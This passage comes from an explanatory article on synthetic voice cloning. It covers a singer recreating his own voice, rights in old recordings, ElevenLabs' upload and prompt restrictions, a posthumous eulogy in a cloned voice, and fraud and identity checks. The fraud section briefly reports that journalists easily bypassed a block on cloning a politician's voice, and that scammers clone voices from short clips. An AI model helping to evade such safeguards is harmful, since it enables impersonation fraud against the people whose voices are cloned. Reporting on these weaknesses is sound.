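| Sound of Darling's voice | No copyright | No copyright, but some states restrict replicas |

A singer can strengthen a claim to a song by keeping drafts, instructions and rejected versions. A tune written before the singer uses the generator is even stronger evidence. Darling already composes on his laptop, so he could start from his own tune if the software let him supply one.

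Owning the copyright wouldn't guarantee a unique tune either. ElevenLabs warns that its software may produce the same or similar audio for different customers. Two folk singers who asked for a slow lament with a fiddle could get nearly the same chorus.

### The band's rights in the old recordings

Other people may have had rights in Darling's old recordings. The person who films a pub performance on a phone normally owns the copyright in the recording, and each musician has rights in their own performance. The songwriter may also have a copyright, though many Irish folk songs are old enough to be free for anyone to use.

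These rights still apply after someone separates the voice from the recording. The finished clip may contain no fiddle, but someone had to copy the whole recording to produce it. ElevenLabs requires its customers to have every right they need, so the customer bears the risk of a mistake.

Nobody has reported a dispute over Darling's recordings, and two of his bandmates performed with the recreated voice, so they were presumably happy for him to use the recordings. A singer who had fallen out with an old band, or whose record label owned the recordings, could find it much harder to get permission. The safest approach is to ask everyone involved for written permission that specifically covers voice cloning, while the singer is still in touch with them.

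### Rules that can stop singers from copying themselves

ElevenLabs' copyright checks cause another problem. The company tells customers to train a Finetune of its music generator on "non-copyrighted tracks you own", but almost no modern recording qualifies, because copyright begins automatically when someone makes a recording. ElevenLabs probably means tracks that its screening doesn't match to a known song, yet it invites artists to upload "released songs" in its launch announcement.

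If the screening matches uploads against a catalogue, it will tend to block the wrong people. It may stop a professional with three albums, who has better recordings and more to lose than an amateur whose unreleased kitchen recordings will probably get through. The exemption for certain business customers doesn't help a singer with a free licence.

ElevenLabs also bans written instructions that include any artist's name, any song title or a distinctive part of any song's lyrics, even the customer's own. Taken literally, this would stop Darling from asking for something in the style of Patrick Darling, or from using the generator to sing one of his old songs again. He could still write new lyrics, as he did for both songs he has performed.

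A separate rule forbids imitating a recording artist's voice in a way likely to mislead people or suggest a false endorsement. This shouldn't affect someone openly recreating their own voice, but it is difficult to show an automatic system that the singer and the customer are the same person.

ElevenLabs has good reasons to be strict about uploaded songs. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* reports that Sony, Universal and Warner sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024 over recordings in their training data. Most of those cases have since settled, and Suno has a licence from Warner. ElevenLabs advertises its music model as trained on cleared material, and accepting uploads of any famous song would quickly ruin that selling point. But its staff already verify the voices of patients who can't pass the spoken check, and they could review those patients'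 old songs in the same way.

### Using a voice after death

*Delivering a eulogy using voice design* (O'Sullivan, 2025), a speech therapist's account, describes J, a woman in London who delivered her own eulogy in a synthetic voice. She was 72 and proud of her Received Pronunciation accent. By the time doctors diagnosed her with progressive bulbar palsy, a form of MND that begins in the speech muscles, her speech was too damaged for voice banking or repair.

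But during the Covid lockdowns, she had recorded her thoughts as voice memos for friends, and at least 20 minutes survived on her phone. SpeakUnique used them to build a voice that O'Sullivan's team thought sounded just like her. She died as they were about to install it on her communication aid. Her friends wrote a eulogy, and the executors of her will agreed to have it read in that voice at her funeral.

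J's executors believed she would have enjoyed speaking "from beyond the grave" because she had a playful and morbid sense of humour. The service's terms did not address this, and required only that artificial voices be clearly identified. O'Sullivan writes that the law is also out of date.

J's friends had a strong case for using her voice in the eulogy. They knew her well, everyone at a funeral knows the dead person isn't really speaking, and nobody stood to profit. One friend was glad to remember her as she sounded before her final illness. But J had agreed to a voice for conversation, and O'Sullivan doesn't report that she ever agreed to a eulogy. Her friends also chose words that mourners heard as hers. They may have chosen well, but she couldn't correct them. The favourable comments come from friends who supported the decision, and a mourner who hated it might not have told the therapist.

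Other uses of a cloned voice would be harder to defend. After a singer dies, his family might use it to tell his children that he approves of a new marriage, or a record label might use it to release songs he never heard. Replaying a song he finished and approved while alive doesn't raise this problem, because it doesn't attribute new words to him.

Heirs can inherit the copyright in someone's lyrics, which in the UK lasts for 70 years after the writer's death. They don't inherit a general right over the voice, and UK data protection law covers only living people. They also don't automatically inherit the ElevenLabs account, because the company doesn't let customers transfer their right to use the service. The company's licence to use the recordings and the clone is permanent, so it continues after the customer's death.

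A person could settle much of this in advance with a signed note kept alongside their will:

- who may use the voice, and who decides if the family disagrees
- whether it may say or sing new words, or only replay finished recordings
- which uses are acceptable, such as a funeral or an unfinished album
- whether anyone may make money from it, and who should receive that money
- where the original recordings are, and when someone should delete the clone

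The note couldn't bind ElevenLabs, and a court might not enforce all of it, but with it J's executors wouldn't have had to guess.

### Fraud and identity checks

An instant clone needs only about 30 seconds of speech, which helps people whose only old recording is a voicemail. It also helps fraudsters, who can clone a voice from a social media video and use it to phone the speaker's parents and ask for money.

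ElevenLabs' main safeguard for professional clones is a spoken check that the customer's voice matches the uploaded recordings. This should stop most impostors, but it can also block patients trying to recover their own voices after their speech has changed, because software that compares only the two voices can't distinguish them from impostors.

ElevenLabs also lets people report that they believe someone has used their voice without consent, through a form linked from its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026). The policy lists removing content and closing accounts among the possible penalties. Reporting depends on the victim finding out, and a scam call may be over in minutes. ElevenLabs doesn't commit to reviewing everything its customers make.

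There is little independent evidence of how well such safeguards work. After someone used ElevenLabs' tools in a robocall imitating President Biden in early 2024, the company blocked clones of certain politicians. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* found that its reporters could easily get round the block. That test is old and covered only one safeguard, so it doesn't show how well the current system works. More recently, the Consumer Federation of America filed a complaint alleging that the choices Speechify, a rival company, made about safeguards contributed to harm, but an allegation doesn't show how well safeguards work.

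Stricter checks make more work for patients. According to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, customers who have used up their attempts should wait 24 hours or contact support. Bridging Voice explains that people who can't pass at all have to request manual verification. They may have to type the request with their eyes, having already sent a charity medical evidence and the name of a health professional to get the free licence.

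Those documents show that someone is ill, but not that the voice in the recordings is theirs. A therapist or relative who knew the person before the illness could confirm whose voice it is. So could an old video of them speaking or singing, and Darling had several. Neither method requires the person to speak, though staff would have to review each case.

Bridging Voice recommends making a professional clone as early as possible, while the person can still pass the spoken check, and saving it until they need it. The charity's partnership with ElevenLabs offers a free licence to anyone with ALS who lives in the US, so people there shouldn't have to wait until their speech has changed.
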